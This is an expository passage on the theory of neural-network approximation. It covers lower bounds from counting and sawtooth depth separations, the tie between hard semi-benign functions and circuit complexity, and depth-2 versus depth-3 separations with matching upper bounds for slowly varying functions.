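Vardi and colleagues prove the first claim by counting. The cube $[0,1]^d$ has $2^d$ corners. Each corner contains a small cube of side $\tfrac14$, with a bump over it that equals $\tfrac14$ on the small cube and falls with slope 1, reaching 0 at distance $\tfrac14$ from the small cube. Bumps at different corners don't overlap. Each pattern $\psi$ of kept and removed bumps gives a function $f_\psi$, the sum of the bumps kept, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. There are $2^{2^d}$ patterns, which is already about $10^{308}$ for $d = 10$.

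These functions are far apart in $L_2$ distance when the input is uniform on the small cubes. If two patterns differ at a fraction $p$ of the corners, their functions differ by $\tfrac14$ on a fraction $p$ of the inputs, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{p}/4$.

A single network can be within $\epsilon$ of many of these functions, but those functions are then within $2\epsilon$ of one another, so their patterns differ at no more than a fraction $64\epsilon^2$ of the corners. Take $\epsilon = 1/d$. Starting from one of the patterns, a list of at most $64 \cdot 2^d/d^2$ corners specifies any of the others, so their number is at most

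$$(2^d+1)^{64 \cdot 2^d/d^2} \;\le\; 2^{(128/d)\,2^d}.$$

From $d = 256$ on, this is at most $2^{2^{d-1}}$. Covering all $2^{2^d}$ patterns therefore takes at least

$$\frac{2^{2^d}}{2^{2^{d-1}}} = 2^{2^{d-1}}$$

different networks. There are only $2^B$ descriptions of $B$ bits, so some pattern needs a network whose description is about $2^{d-1}$ bits long. A network with $s$ neurons has at most about $s(s+d)$ weights. If each weight takes $\text{poly}(d)$ bits, $s$ must be at least $2^{d/2}$ divided by a polynomial. Vardi and colleagues state only that the size is superpolynomial, but their count gives this exponential bound.

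The limit on the bits per weight makes it possible to count the networks. It also keeps the comparison fair, because the networks compiled from algorithms for benign functions have weights of polynomially many bits too.

The same count shows that nearly every pattern is hard, so tossing a coin for each corner almost certainly gives a hard function. But this function is a table of $2^d$ random bits, with a new table for every $d$ and no rule that generates them. One could instead define $f$ by the first pattern, in alphabetical order, that no small network approximates. The obvious way to evaluate this $f$ is to compare each pattern in turn with all small networks, which takes doubly exponential time, and benign functions are allowed at most exponential time. Some cleverer rule might produce hard patterns within that limit, but nobody has proved that one does, so it is unknown whether these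 functions are benign.

### A computable function with too many teeth

The sawtooth has an efficient algorithm but breaks the smoothness condition. It is the wave $\varphi^k$ from the deep digit extractor, and it has $2^{k-1}$ teeth but takes only $2k$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) showed why each further application of the tent $\varphi$ doubles the number of teeth. Since $\varphi$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back, applying any function after it produces that function's whole graph twice, once forwards and once backwards. The wave consists of $2^k$ straight pieces with slopes $\pm 2^k$.

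A network with few layers cannot approximate a function with so many teeth, which can be proved by counting straight pieces. The sum of two functions with $p$ and $q$ pieces has at most $p+q$ pieces, because it bends only where one of them does. Their composition can have $pq$ pieces, because the values of each inner piece can span all the pieces of the outer function. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, called this difference "an early sign of the benefits of depth".

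Suppose a network with one input variable has $m$ neurons in each hidden layer. A first-layer neuron has at most 2 pieces, so a weighted sum of $m$ of them has at most $2m$ pieces. The ReLU in the second layer at most doubles this to $4m$, and a weighted sum of $m$ second-layer neurons has at most $4m^2$. After $\ell$ hidden layers the output has at most $(2m)^\ell$ pieces.

Having too few pieces forces a large error. A network $N$ with $P$ pieces bends at no more than $P-1$ points, so it is a straight line across all but $P-1$ of the teeth. A tooth is symmetric, so the straight line closest to it is the horizontal one at height $\tfrac12$, whose mean squared error is $\tfrac1{12}$. For $x$ uniform on $[0,1]$ this gives

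$$\|\varphi^k - N\|_{L_2}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{12}\left(1 - \frac{P-1}{2^{k-1}}\right).$$

For $k = 20$, the sawtooth has 524,288 teeth and 1,048,576 pieces, and 40 hidden neurons compute it exactly. A network with two hidden layers of width 100 has at most $200^2 = 40{,}000$ pieces, so it bends inside fewer than 8% of the teeth. Its root mean squared error in approximating the sawtooth is at least 0.277. The constant function $\tfrac12$, which needs no hidden neurons, has an error of 0.289.

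Telgarsky's earlier paper proves a version for yes-or-no labels. If $n$ points on a line have alternating labels, a function with $t$ pieces mislabels at least a fraction $(n-4t)/(3n)$ of them. For $n = 2^{20}$ and $t = 40{,}000$, this fraction is about 28%.

At $k = 20$ the bound doesn't rule out a somewhat wider network, but the required width grows exponentially with $k$. An error of 0.2 requires about $0.52 \cdot 2^{k-1}$ pieces. For $k = 100$ and two hidden layers, the width must be about $3 \times 10^{14}$, while the deep network has 200 hidden neurons. Adding some layers doesn't help if the number of teeth in the target grows faster than the number of pieces the network can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual choice, which is a target built from $L^2+2$ compositions and a network with $L$ layers. With $L$ hidden layers, counting pieces gives the requirement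 $(2m)^L > 2^{L^2}$, so the width $m$ must exceed $2^{L-1}$. For $L = 20$ that is more than half a million neurons per layer, compared with 804 in the whole deep network.

The function $f_d(\mathbf{x}) = \varphi^d(x_1)$ applies the $d$-fold sawtooth to the first of $d$ coordinates and ignores the rest. Fixing the other coordinates turns a network for $f_d$ into a network of one variable with the same widths, so the one-variable bound also applies to $f_d$. Networks with a fixed number of layers need exponential width for $f_d$, and networks with $d$ hidden layers need $2d$ hidden neurons. The Lipschitz constant of $f_d$ is $2^d$, so $f_d$ isn't benign.

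This advantage of depth depends on large weights. If the tent is multiplied by some $a \le \tfrac12$, so that its slopes are at most 1, composing $L$ copies gives $a(2a)^{L-1}\varphi$, which has a single low tooth for every $L$. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that the benefit of depth for the sawtooth disappears when networks are measured by a norm of their weights instead of their number of neurons. Random weights don't produce the doubling either. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a randomly initialized network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons has 114 linear regions, and one with two inputs and five hidden layers of five neurons has 110.

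### Steep enough to defeat every polynomial-size network

The function $f_d$ is hard only for networks with too few layers. To be hard at every depth, a function needs more teeth than any polynomial-size network has pieces. If the hidden layers have widths $m_1, \dots, m_\ell$, the output has at most $(2m_1)(2m_2)\cdots(2m_\ell)$ pieces. Since $2m \le 2^m$ for every whole number $m \ge 1$, this product is at most $2^s$, where $s$ is the total number of hidden neurons. So approximating $\varphi^k$ to within 0.2 takes at least $k-1$ hidden neurons at any depth, and $2k$ are enough to compute it exactly.

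Vardi and colleagues therefore take $k = d^{\log d}$, which grows faster than any polynomial in $d$. For $d = 100$, with the logarithm to base 2, the network needs about $2 \times 10^{13}$ neurons. The Lipschitz constant is $2^{d^{\log d}}$, which grows faster than exponentially in $d$.

An algorithm that reads polynomially many bits cannot detect these teeth. If it reads $c$ bits of $x_1$, it receives a multiple of $2^{-c}$. But $\varphi^k$ is 0 at every multiple of $2^{-(k-1)}$, and for large $d$ any polynomial number of bits $c$ is below $k-1$. An algorithm that ignores its input and returns 0 is therefore exactly right on every input it can receive. By the definition, this function is about as easy to compute as a function can be, yet no polynomial-size network approximates it well. When the Lipschitz constant is polynomial, the values on a fine grid determine the function everywhere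 up to a small error. Without a bound on steepness, they don't constrain the function between the grid points, so we learn very little about a function from knowing that it is efficiently computable.

### The barrier for semi-benign functions

Semi-benign functions are less steep than that, with a Lipschitz constant of at most $2^{\text{poly}(d)}$. Polynomially many bits per coordinate are enough to resolve their variation, so hiding teeth between grid points no longer works.

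Vardi and colleagues prove that if some semi-benign function has no polynomial-size networks that approximate it, under a distribution with polynomially bounded marginal density, then $\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{P/poly}$. Suppose instead that every problem in $\mathsf{EXP}$ has polynomial-size circuits. The algorithm for a semi-benign function outputs several bits, but $\mathsf{EXP}$ contains only yes-or-no problems, so the proof adds input bits that select which output bit to return. This gives a problem in $\mathsf{EXP}$, which by assumption has polynomial-size circuits. One copy of the circuit for each output bit computes the whole output. The deep digit extractor supplies the polynomially many digits the circuits need, using polynomially many neurons, and the circuits themselves can be compiled into a network. Every semi-benign function would then have polynomial-size networks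 that approximate it.

So finding a hard semi-benign function would also prove $\mathsf{EXP} \not\subseteq \mathsf{P/poly}$, which remains unproved. Weaker statements are easy to prove. For any fixed $k$, a brute-force search through all circuits with $n^k$ gates finds, in exponential time, a function of $n$ bits that none of them computes. $\mathsf{EXP}$ therefore contains a function that needs more than $n^5$ gates, another that needs more than $n^{50}$, and so on. But nobody has found a single function in $\mathsf{EXP}$ for which the number of gates needed outgrows every polynomial.

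### How close an explicit hard function comes

Complexity theorists have come closer by giving the algorithm more power. A circuit can take the description of a smaller circuit with $n$ inputs and $s$ gates and output the smaller circuit's truth table, the list of its $2^n$ answers. If the descriptions are shorter than $2^n$ bits, some tables never appear as outputs, and each missing table belongs to a function that needs more than $s$ gates. Finding a string that a given circuit never outputs is called the range avoidance problem. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) notes that a deterministic algorithm that solves this problem for the truth-table circuit amounts to a circuit lower bound for $\mathsf{E}$, the class of problems solvable in time $2^{\mathcal{O}(n)}$.

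No such algorithm is known, but there is one for a larger class, $\mathsf{S_2E}$ (symmetric exponential time). Its definition involves two advocates, one arguing for "yes" and one for "no". Each submits a proof of length $2^{\mathcal{O}(n)}$, and a verifier reads both in exponential time. A problem is in $\mathsf{S_2E}$ if, on every input, the advocate with the right answer has a proof that convinces the verifier no matter what the other submits.

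Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2023), in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*, proved that $\mathsf{S_2E}$ contains functions that need $2^n/n$ gates, provided the verifier receives one extra bit of advice for each input length. Li (2023), in a paper with the same main title, simplified the proof, removed the advice, and showed that the hardness holds at every large input length. Li describes a circuit with $s$ gates in $(s+1)(7+\log(n+s))$ bits. For $n = 256$ and $s = 2^n/n = 2^{248}$, that is about $255 \cdot 2^{248}$ bits, just under the $256 \cdot 2^{248}$ bits in a truth table, which leaves almost no room to raise $s$.

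These theorems are about Boolean circuits, but they also apply to networks, because a circuit can simulate a network by doing its arithmetic in binary. With $s$ neurons and $b$-bit weights, the numbers inside the network have at most on the order of $s(b + \log s)$ bits, and there are about $s^2$ weights to multiply by, so the simulation takes roughly $s^3 b(b+\log s)$ gates. If a function needs $2^n/n$ gates and $b$ is polynomial in $n$, the network needs at least $2^{n/3}$ neurons, up to a polynomial factor, which is weaker than the circuit bound but still exponential.

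The function also has to be extended from bit strings to the cube. The extension has Lipschitz constant 4 and agrees with the original function at the corners, so a network with $L_\infty$ error at most $\tfrac13$ would distinguish 0 from 1 at every corner, and the bound applies. A network with small $L_2$ error, however, can still be wrong at 1% of the corners, and Li's theorem doesn't rule out small circuits that are right at the other 99%. Since Li's algorithm produces the whole truth table, one can encode the table with an error-correcting code that lets a small circuit recover any original entry from a few encoded entries, even if 1% of the encoded entries are wrong. The encoded table is the truth table of another function in $\mathsf{S_2E}$, with a constant factor more input bits, and a small network that is right at 99% of this function's corners would give a small circuit for the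 original function.

Unlike the coin-toss functions, this family is defined by one rule for all $d$. It is smooth and needs exponentially large networks, and the only condition for being benign that it isn't known to meet is having an exponential-time algorithm. If $\mathsf{P}$ equalled $\mathsf{NP}$ (the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time), $\mathsf{S_2E}$ would equal $\mathsf{E}$ and the family would be benign.

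Without competing proofs, the known bounds are much weaker:

| Class | What the algorithm may use | Gates that some function in it needs |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{P}$ | polynomial time | order $n(\log n)^\eta$, for some $\eta > 0$ |
| $\mathsf{EXP}$ | exponential time | more than $n^k$, for each fixed $k$ separately |
| $\mathsf{E^{NP}}$ | time $2^{\mathcal{O}(n)}$ and free answers to $\mathsf{NP}$ questions | order $n\sqrt{\log n}$ |
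| $\mathsf{S_2E}$ | two competing proofs of length $2^{\mathcal{O}(n)}$ | $2^n/n$ |

The entries for $\mathsf{P}$ and $\mathsf{E^{NP}}$ date from autumn 2026. The one for $\mathsf{E^{NP}}$ follows from OpenAI's faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT, as Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*. The one for $\mathsf{P}$ concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the words in a list are different, and comes from an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives the exact statement. For $2^w$ words of $2w$ bits, $n$ bits in all, a circuit needs more than $(n w^\eta - 3n)/4$ gates once $w$ is large. The proof does not determine $\eta$. This bound implies almost nothing about network size, because one neuron can add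 up all $n$ inputs, which alone takes a circuit about $n$ gates.

A theorem by Chukhin and colleagues once offered another route to a near-maximal bound. They proved that either some problem in $\mathsf{NE}$, whose solutions an algorithm can check in time $2^{\mathcal{O}(n)}$, needs circuits of size $2^n/(2n)$, or a version of Valiant's conjecture $\mathsf{VP} \neq \mathsf{VNP}$ is true, or both. Valiant's conjecture is that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without its minus signs. Refuting the version in the theorem would have given the bound for $\mathsf{NE}$. But Anthropic and OpenAI proved the conjecture on 23 November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and that version follows from it. The theorem therefore holds whether or not $\mathsf{NE}$ contains a hard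 problem. The proof of the conjecture doesn't give a hard function for networks either, because it only rules out small circuits that compute the permanent exactly by adding and multiplying, and a network may approximate the permanent and may work on binary digits.

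## Two-layer networks and rapidly varying functions: the role of the Lipschitz constant

A depth-2 network, which has a single hidden layer, can need exponentially many neurons to approximate a function, even when the function can be computed efficiently and has a polynomial Lipschitz constant. Eldan and Shamir (2015) gave the first proof of this for a continuous function of real inputs in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*. Daniely (2017) gave a much shorter proof for a different function in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*. Both functions oscillate very fast. Researchers later studied whether the difficulty comes from the high dimension or from the oscillation, and found that many slowly varying functions are easy to approximate at depth 2.

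### One neuron varies in one direction

A hidden neuron computes $[\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{x}\rangle + b]_+$, so its output changes only when $\mathbf{x}$ moves along $\mathbf{w}$. A ridge function is a function of a single weighted sum, and a depth-2 network is a sum of ridge functions. Eldan and Shamir's target function is nearly radial. A radial function depends only on the length $\|\mathbf{x}\|$, so it varies equally in every direction.

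Their proof uses the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a combination of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector that points in the direction in which the wave varies, and the vector is longer when the wave varies faster. A ridge function contains only waves that vary along $\mathbf{w}$, so all its frequency vectors lie on one line through the origin. The frequency vectors of a network with $k$ hidden neurons lie on $k$ such lines.

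The input distribution thickens these lines. If the density is $\varphi^2$, the mean squared error of a network $f$ against a target $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(f-g)^2 = \int (f\varphi - g\varphi)^2 = \int \left(\widehat{f\varphi} - \widehat{g\varphi}\right)^2,$$

where the hat denotes the Fourier transform, which preserves the total square. Multiplying by $\varphi$ spreads each frequency over a region the shape of $\hat\varphi$. Eldan and Shamir choose $\varphi$ so that $\hat\varphi$ is 1 on a ball of volume 1 and 0 outside it. The radius $R$ of this ball is between $\sqrt{d}/5$ and $\sqrt{d}/2$. The $k$ lines become $k$ tubes of radius $R$.

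Tubes fill almost none of a high-dimensional space far from the origin. On the sphere of radius $2R$, a tube contains only the points within 30 degrees of its axis, which make up at most a fraction $2^{-(d-1)}$ of the sphere. For $d = 100$, $10^{18}$ tubes together cover less than one part in $10^{11}$ of this sphere, and an even smaller fraction of larger ones. If $g\varphi$ is radial, its transform is spread evenly over each sphere. If a fixed share of that transform also lies beyond radius $2R$, a network with fewer than exponentially many neurons can match almost none of that share.

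The target that achieves this is a sum of thin shells with signs,

$$\tilde g(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \epsilon_i \,\mathbf{1}\{\|\mathbf{x}\| \in \Delta_i\}, \qquad \epsilon_i \in \{-1, +1\},$$

where the intervals $\Delta_i$ cut the range from $\alpha\sqrt{d}$ to $2\alpha\sqrt{d}$ into order $d^2$ pieces, for a constant $\alpha$. (The sum leaves out shells on which $\varphi$ is close to 0.) A thin shell has sharp edges, so at least a quarter of its squared size is at frequencies beyond $2R$. The shells could still cancel one another there. With random signs the cross terms average to zero, so at least one choice of signs preserves the quarter.

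This argument leaves the signs unspecified, but one can choose them one at a time, giving each new shell the sign that makes the inner product of its high-frequency part with the sum so far non-negative. These inner products are one-dimensional integrals that an algorithm can compute numerically, so evaluating the target takes little computation. Replacing the jumps by ramps makes the target continuous, with slopes polynomial in $d$.

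A depth-3 network of width of order $d^{19/4}$ expresses the resulting function, but every depth-2 network of width at most $ce^{cd}$ has a mean squared error of at least $c$, for some constant $c > 0$. The theorem doesn't limit the weights of the depth-2 network. Each hidden neuron may also have its own activation function, chosen to suit the target, because the proof only requires each neuron's output to vary along a single direction.

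The target doesn't have to be radial. Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2022), in *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, used the same strategy for

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\left(2\pi i\, d^2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} [x_k]_+\right).$$

In each region where the signs of the coordinates are fixed, the function is a single wave whose frequency vector has $d^2$ in the positive coordinates and 0 in the others. The $2^d$ sign patterns therefore give $2^d$ different frequency vectors. A depth-2 network needs at least $1.3^d/(10^4d^3)$ neurons to achieve an $L_2$ error below $\tfrac12$. This bound is about 25 for $d = 100$ and nearly $10^{12}$ for $d = 200$.

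### The price of unlimited weights

Both proofs need heavy-tailed input distributions, in which very large inputs are fairly common. In Eldan and Shamir's distribution for $d = 100$, the probability that $\|\mathbf{x}\|$ exceeds a large $r$ is about $2/r$, so about one input in 500 has length over 1,000, and the average length is infinite. By contrast, nearly all inputs from the standard Gaussian distribution have length close to 10. Venturi and colleagues explain that if the distribution is too concentrated, $\hat\varphi$ spreads out and the tubes become thick enough to overlap.

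The definition of a benign function requires inputs in a cube, and cutting off the tail of the input distribution is not enough to satisfy it. The tail's probability shrinks only polynomially as the cutoff radius grows, while a ReLU network with unrestricted weights can grow arbitrarily fast. Safran points out that such a network's entire error might therefore lie in the discarded tail. If so, the theorem would imply nothing about its error on the remaining inputs.

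### Daniely's function of an inner product

Daniely avoids heavy tails but limits the weights. The input is a pair $\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}'$ of vectors of length 1, drawn uniformly and independently from the unit sphere, and the target is

$$F(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = \sin\left(\pi d^3 \langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}'\rangle\right).$$

The inner product here is a real number between $-1$ and $1$, whereas $\mathrm{IP}_d$ takes two vectors of bits and returns the parity of the number of shared 1s. The two are related by $\mathrm{IP}_d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \sin^2(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\langle \mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}\rangle)$ when the inputs are bits. But Daniely's proof depends on the symmetry of the sphere and on far more oscillations than this formula has, so it doesn't imply that $\mathrm{IP}_d$ is hard.

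The proof covers any function $F(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = f(\langle\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}'\rangle)$. It measures how badly polynomials fit $f$ by $A_n$, the root mean squared distance from $f$ to the closest polynomial of degree less than $n$. For the sine, this distance stays large up to a high degree. With $d = 100$, the inner product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.1 in size, and between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ the sine completes 100,000 full waves. A polynomial of degree below 10,000 changes sign fewer than 10,000 times, so it cannot match these oscillations.

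Functions on the sphere have a counterpart to waves called spherical harmonics, grouped by degree. Let $D_n$ be the number of mutually orthogonal harmonics of degree $n$. The degree-$n$ part of $F$ is an equal mixture of $D_n$ orthogonal products, each a harmonic in $\mathbf{x}$ times the same harmonic in $\mathbf{x}'$. A neuron sees $\mathbf{x}$ only through one weighted sum and $\mathbf{x}'$ only through another, so the part of it that can match $F$ at degree $n$ is a single product. Its correlation with the degree-$n$ part of $F$ is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{D_n}$. If $g_1, \dots, g_r$ are the neurons' contributions to the output, with the output constant counted as one of them, this leads to

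$$\Big\|F - \sum_{j=1}^r g_j\Big\|^2 \;\ge\; A_n\left(A_n - \frac{2\sum_j \|g_j\|}{\sqrt{D_n}}\right).$$

For the error to be small, the sum of the sizes $\|g_j\|$ must be comparable to $\sqrt{D_n}$. A network can reach this sum with many neurons or with very large ones, so Daniely has to bound the weights. For $d = 100$ and $n = d^2$, $\sqrt{D_n}$ is about $10^{119}$. With weights of at most $2^{100}$, each neuron contributes at most about $3 \times 10^{61}$. After accounting for constant factors, a depth-2 network needs more than $10^{55}$ neurons for a mean squared error of about 0.0003. In general, when the weights are at most $2^d$, the number of neurons grows at least like $2^{c\,d\log d}$ for some $c > 0$.

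This example answers the opening question for depth 2 when weights are at most exponential. The sine of an inner product takes polynomial time to compute, its Lipschitz constant is polynomial in $d$, and each coordinate of a random unit vector has a density of at most order $\sqrt{d}$. The function is therefore polynomial-time benign once it is shifted and rescaled to the cube, but no depth-2 network of polynomial size with such weights approximates it.

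### What the third layer does

A depth-3 network can first compute a number from all the coordinates and then apply a function of one variable to that number. Functions of one variable take few neurons to approximate. If such a function $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on $[-R,R]$, at most $2RL/\epsilon$ ReLU neurons are needed to approximate it to within $\epsilon$ everywhere on that interval.

For a radial target, the number to compute is $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 = x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2$. The first hidden layer has a group of neurons for each square. Each neuron in the second hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, which adds up the squares, and together these neurons apply the one-variable function. Daniely's target also reduces to squares, because for unit vectors

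$$\langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}'\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(x_i + x_i')^2}{2} - 1 .$$

The sine magnifies any error in the inner product by up to $L = \pi d^3$, so each of the $d$ squares must be accurate to $\epsilon/(2dL)$. This accuracy requires $16dL/\epsilon$ neurons per square, or $16\pi d^5/\epsilon$ in total, and the second hidden layer needs only $2L/\epsilon$. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the width is about $5 \times 10^{13}$. A network this wide is too large to build, but the width is polynomial in $d$ and more than 40 orders of magnitude below the depth-2 bound.

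The choice of domain isn't essential either. In *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026) proved a separation for standard Gaussian inputs and the target $\sin(4\pi\sqrt{d}\,\|\mathbf{x}\|^2)$, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. Because the target is radial, replacing a neuron by its average over all rotations doesn't change its correlation with the target. This averaging shrinks the neuron's degree-$d$ part by a factor of at least $2^{d/4}$, and its higher-degree parts by even more. The sine oscillates too fast for low-degree polynomials to fit it, so a depth-2 network needs on the order of $2^{d/4}/M$ neurons, where $M$ bounds the size of each neuron's contribution.

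| Result | Inputs | Weights at depth 2 | Neurons needed at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | heavy-tailed, radial | unrestricted | $ce^{cd}$ |
| Venturi and colleagues | heavy-tailed, independent coordinates | unrestricted | $1.3^d/(10^4d^3)$ |
| Daniely | pairs of random unit vectors | at most $2^d$ | $2^{c\,d\log d}$ |
| Bortolotto and colleagues | standard Gaussian | growing more slowly than exponentially | order $2^{d/4}/M$ |

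Safran has since proved an exponential separation between depths 2 and 3 that allows unrestricted weights and keeps all inputs in a bounded region. The target has Lipschitz constant 1, but the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin, and shrinking the region to constant radius makes the target exponentially steep. Nobody has yet proved such a separation with unrestricted weights in which the radius, the Lipschitz constant and the inverse of the required accuracy are all polynomial in $d$.

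### Trading steepness for accuracy or radius

All four targets vary faster as $d$ grows. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019) asked how much of the hardness remains if the Lipschitz constant cannot grow. As noted earlier, rescaling makes a function less steep only by enlarging its domain or requiring a more accurate approximation.

Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ on a ball of radius $r$, and every network of a given depth and width has a root mean squared error of at least $\epsilon$. There are two ways to get a function with Lipschitz constant 1:

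| New function | Lipschitz constant | Radius of the domain | Error no such network can beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(\mathbf{x})$, unchanged | $L$ | $r$ | $\epsilon$ |
| $f(\mathbf{x})/L$ | 1 | $r$ | $\epsilon/L$ |
| $f(\mathbf{x}/L)$ | 1 | $rL$ | $\epsilon$ |

If the theorem bounds the weights, that bound has to be rescaled as well.

One example is $\sin(2\pi d^3\|\mathbf{x}\|^2)$ on the unit ball, a radial function to which Safran and colleagues reduce Daniely's target. Its slope is at most $4\pi d^3$, which is 12,566 for $d = 10$. If some class of networks cannot approximate it with error below 0.1, dividing the function by 12,566 gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1 and an error bound of 0.000008. But the values of the rescaled function lie between $-0.00008$ and $0.00008$, so the constant 0 approximates it to within 0.00008 with no hidden neurons. The rescaled function is therefore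 hard to approximate only when extreme accuracy is required. Stretching the domain to radius 12,566 instead also gives Lipschitz constant 1, but it keeps the error bound at 0.1 and does not change the number of oscillations between the centre and the edge.

So if any of the three quantities in a theorem depends on $d$, it is unclear whether the dimension alone causes the hardness. Safran and colleagues illustrate this with the cone $\max\{0, 1 - \|\mathbf{x}\|\}$, which has Lipschitz constant 1 and doesn't oscillate. They show that a depth-2 network needs exponential width to approximate the cone to accuracy of order $d^{-6}$ under a rescaled version of Eldan and Shamir's heavy-tailed distribution.

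The proof builds a steep function out of two cones. For a radius $r$ and a small $\delta$, the combination

$$\frac{r+\delta}{\delta}\max\left\{0, 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|}{r+\delta}\right\} - \frac{r}{\delta}\max\left\{0, 1 - \frac{\|\mathbf{x}\|}{r}\right\}$$

equals 1 inside the ball of radius $r$ and falls to 0 over a distance $\delta$. Two copies of a small network for the cone would therefore give a small network for this near-indicator of a ball. Earlier work had shown that some such indicators need exponential width at an accuracy of order $1/d^2$. The factors of about $r/\delta$ magnify the errors of the two copies, which is why the cone itself must be approximated so accurately.

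Under Vardi and colleagues' definition, which requires approximation to every accuracy of the form $1/\text{poly}(d)$, the cone separates depth 2 from depth 3 for that distribution. But for $d = 1{,}000$, $d^{-6}$ is $10^{-18}$, which is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary double-precision arithmetic. The result does not settle whether the cone is hard for depth-2 networks to approximate at a fixed accuracy such as 0.01.

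### Slowly varying functions are often easy

For radial functions, fixing all three quantities removes the hardness. Safran and colleagues prove that depth-2 networks can approximate every radial function with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit ball, to within $\epsilon$ at every point, with width at most

$$\exp\left(\mathcal{O}\left(\epsilon^{-9}\log(d/\epsilon)\right)\right).$$

For any fixed $\epsilon$, this width is polynomial in $d$. The degree is of order $10^9$ for $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the theorem rules out exponential growth but doesn't give a usable network. For fixed $d$, the width is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. In general it cannot be polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, as the cone shows.

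The construction starts from neurons that compute $e^{\langle \mathbf{w},\mathbf{x}\rangle}$, with $\mathbf{w}$ drawn at random from the unit sphere. No direction is special, so the average of many such neurons is close to a function of $\|\mathbf{x}\|$ alone, and $36/\epsilon^2$ of them are enough for accuracy $\epsilon$ in any dimension. Each exponential is a function of one variable, so ReLU neurons can replace it. Combining rescaled copies of the average isolates the powers $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2, \|\mathbf{x}\|^4, \dots$, and a polynomial in these approximates the target. The required network size rises steeply with the degree of the polynomial. A slowly varying function needs only a low degree, but low-degree polynomials approximate Daniely's sine poorly, and the lower bound relies on this.

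Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, dropped the assumption that the function is radial. They measure $L_2$ error under the uniform distribution on $[-1,1]^d$ and show that for every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $\epsilon \le L/2$, a depth-2 network of width

$$e^{\mathcal{O}(m)}, \qquad m = \min\{\, s\log(2 + d/s),\;\; d\log(2 + s/d) \,\}, \qquad s = (L/\epsilon)^2,$$

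is enough. If $L/\epsilon$ is constant, the first term is smaller for large $d$ and the width is polynomial in $d$. If $d$ is constant, the second term makes the width polynomial in $L/\epsilon$. Once $L/\epsilon$ reaches order $\sqrt{d}$, both terms are at least of order $d$, so the bound is exponential and consistent with the hardness of rapidly varying functions.

The main step is easiest to see for a function that takes the same values on opposite faces of the cube. Such a function is a sum of waves whose frequency vectors $K$ have whole-number coordinates. Let $\alpha_K$ be the coefficient of the wave with frequency vector $K$. Taking slopes multiplies that coefficient by $\pi\|K\|$ in size, and the slope is never more than $L$, so

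$$\pi^2\sum_K \alpha_K^2\,\|K\|^2 \le L^2 .$$

The waves with $\|K\| > k$ therefore have a total squared size of at most $L^2/(\pi k)^2$, and dropping them gives an $L_2$ error of at most $L/(\pi k)$. With $L = 1$ and $k = 2$, the error is at most 0.16. The number of frequency vectors of length at most 2 grows like $d^4$, and is about 64 million for $d = 100$. Each wave is a ridge function, so a depth-2 ReLU network can approximate it. If a function doesn't match on opposite faces, reflecting and rescaling it makes it match.

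Keeping only the constant term already gives an error of at most $L/\pi$ for these functions, whatever the dimension. At a uniformly random point, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 is rarely far from its mean, even though the cube's opposite corners are $2\sqrt{d}$ apart.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, but only for networks whose hidden weights are random and whose output weights alone are adjustable. One of their hard functions is

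$$4\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\sin\left(\pi(x_1 + \dots + x_\ell)\right).$$

For $d = 100$ and $\ell = 50$, approximating the function with an error of $\epsilon$ takes at least $2.5 \times 10^{28}$ random neurons. Yet the function depends only on the sum $x_1 + \dots + x_{50}$, so fewer than 1,800 neurons are enough if the designer points them all in the direction of that sum. The lower bound applies only when the directions are chosen at random, so it doesn't show that the function is hard for depth-2 networks in general.

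Their upper bound also applies only to average error under one distribution. A network with a small average error on the cube can still be wrong near exponentially many points, and another distribution could put most of its probability there.

Venturi and colleagues obtained small errors at every point by assuming that the target is itself a deep network with bounded weights. The absolute values of the weights into each neuron must add up to at most a constant, and the inputs must lie in a region of constant diameter. If the target has two hidden layers, $p$ neurons in the first of them and activations with Lipschitz constant 1, then a depth-2 network of width

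$$\exp\left(\mathcal{O}\left(\epsilon^{-3}\log(p/\epsilon)\right)\right)$$

approximates it to within $\epsilon$. For fixed $\epsilon$ this is polynomial in $p$.

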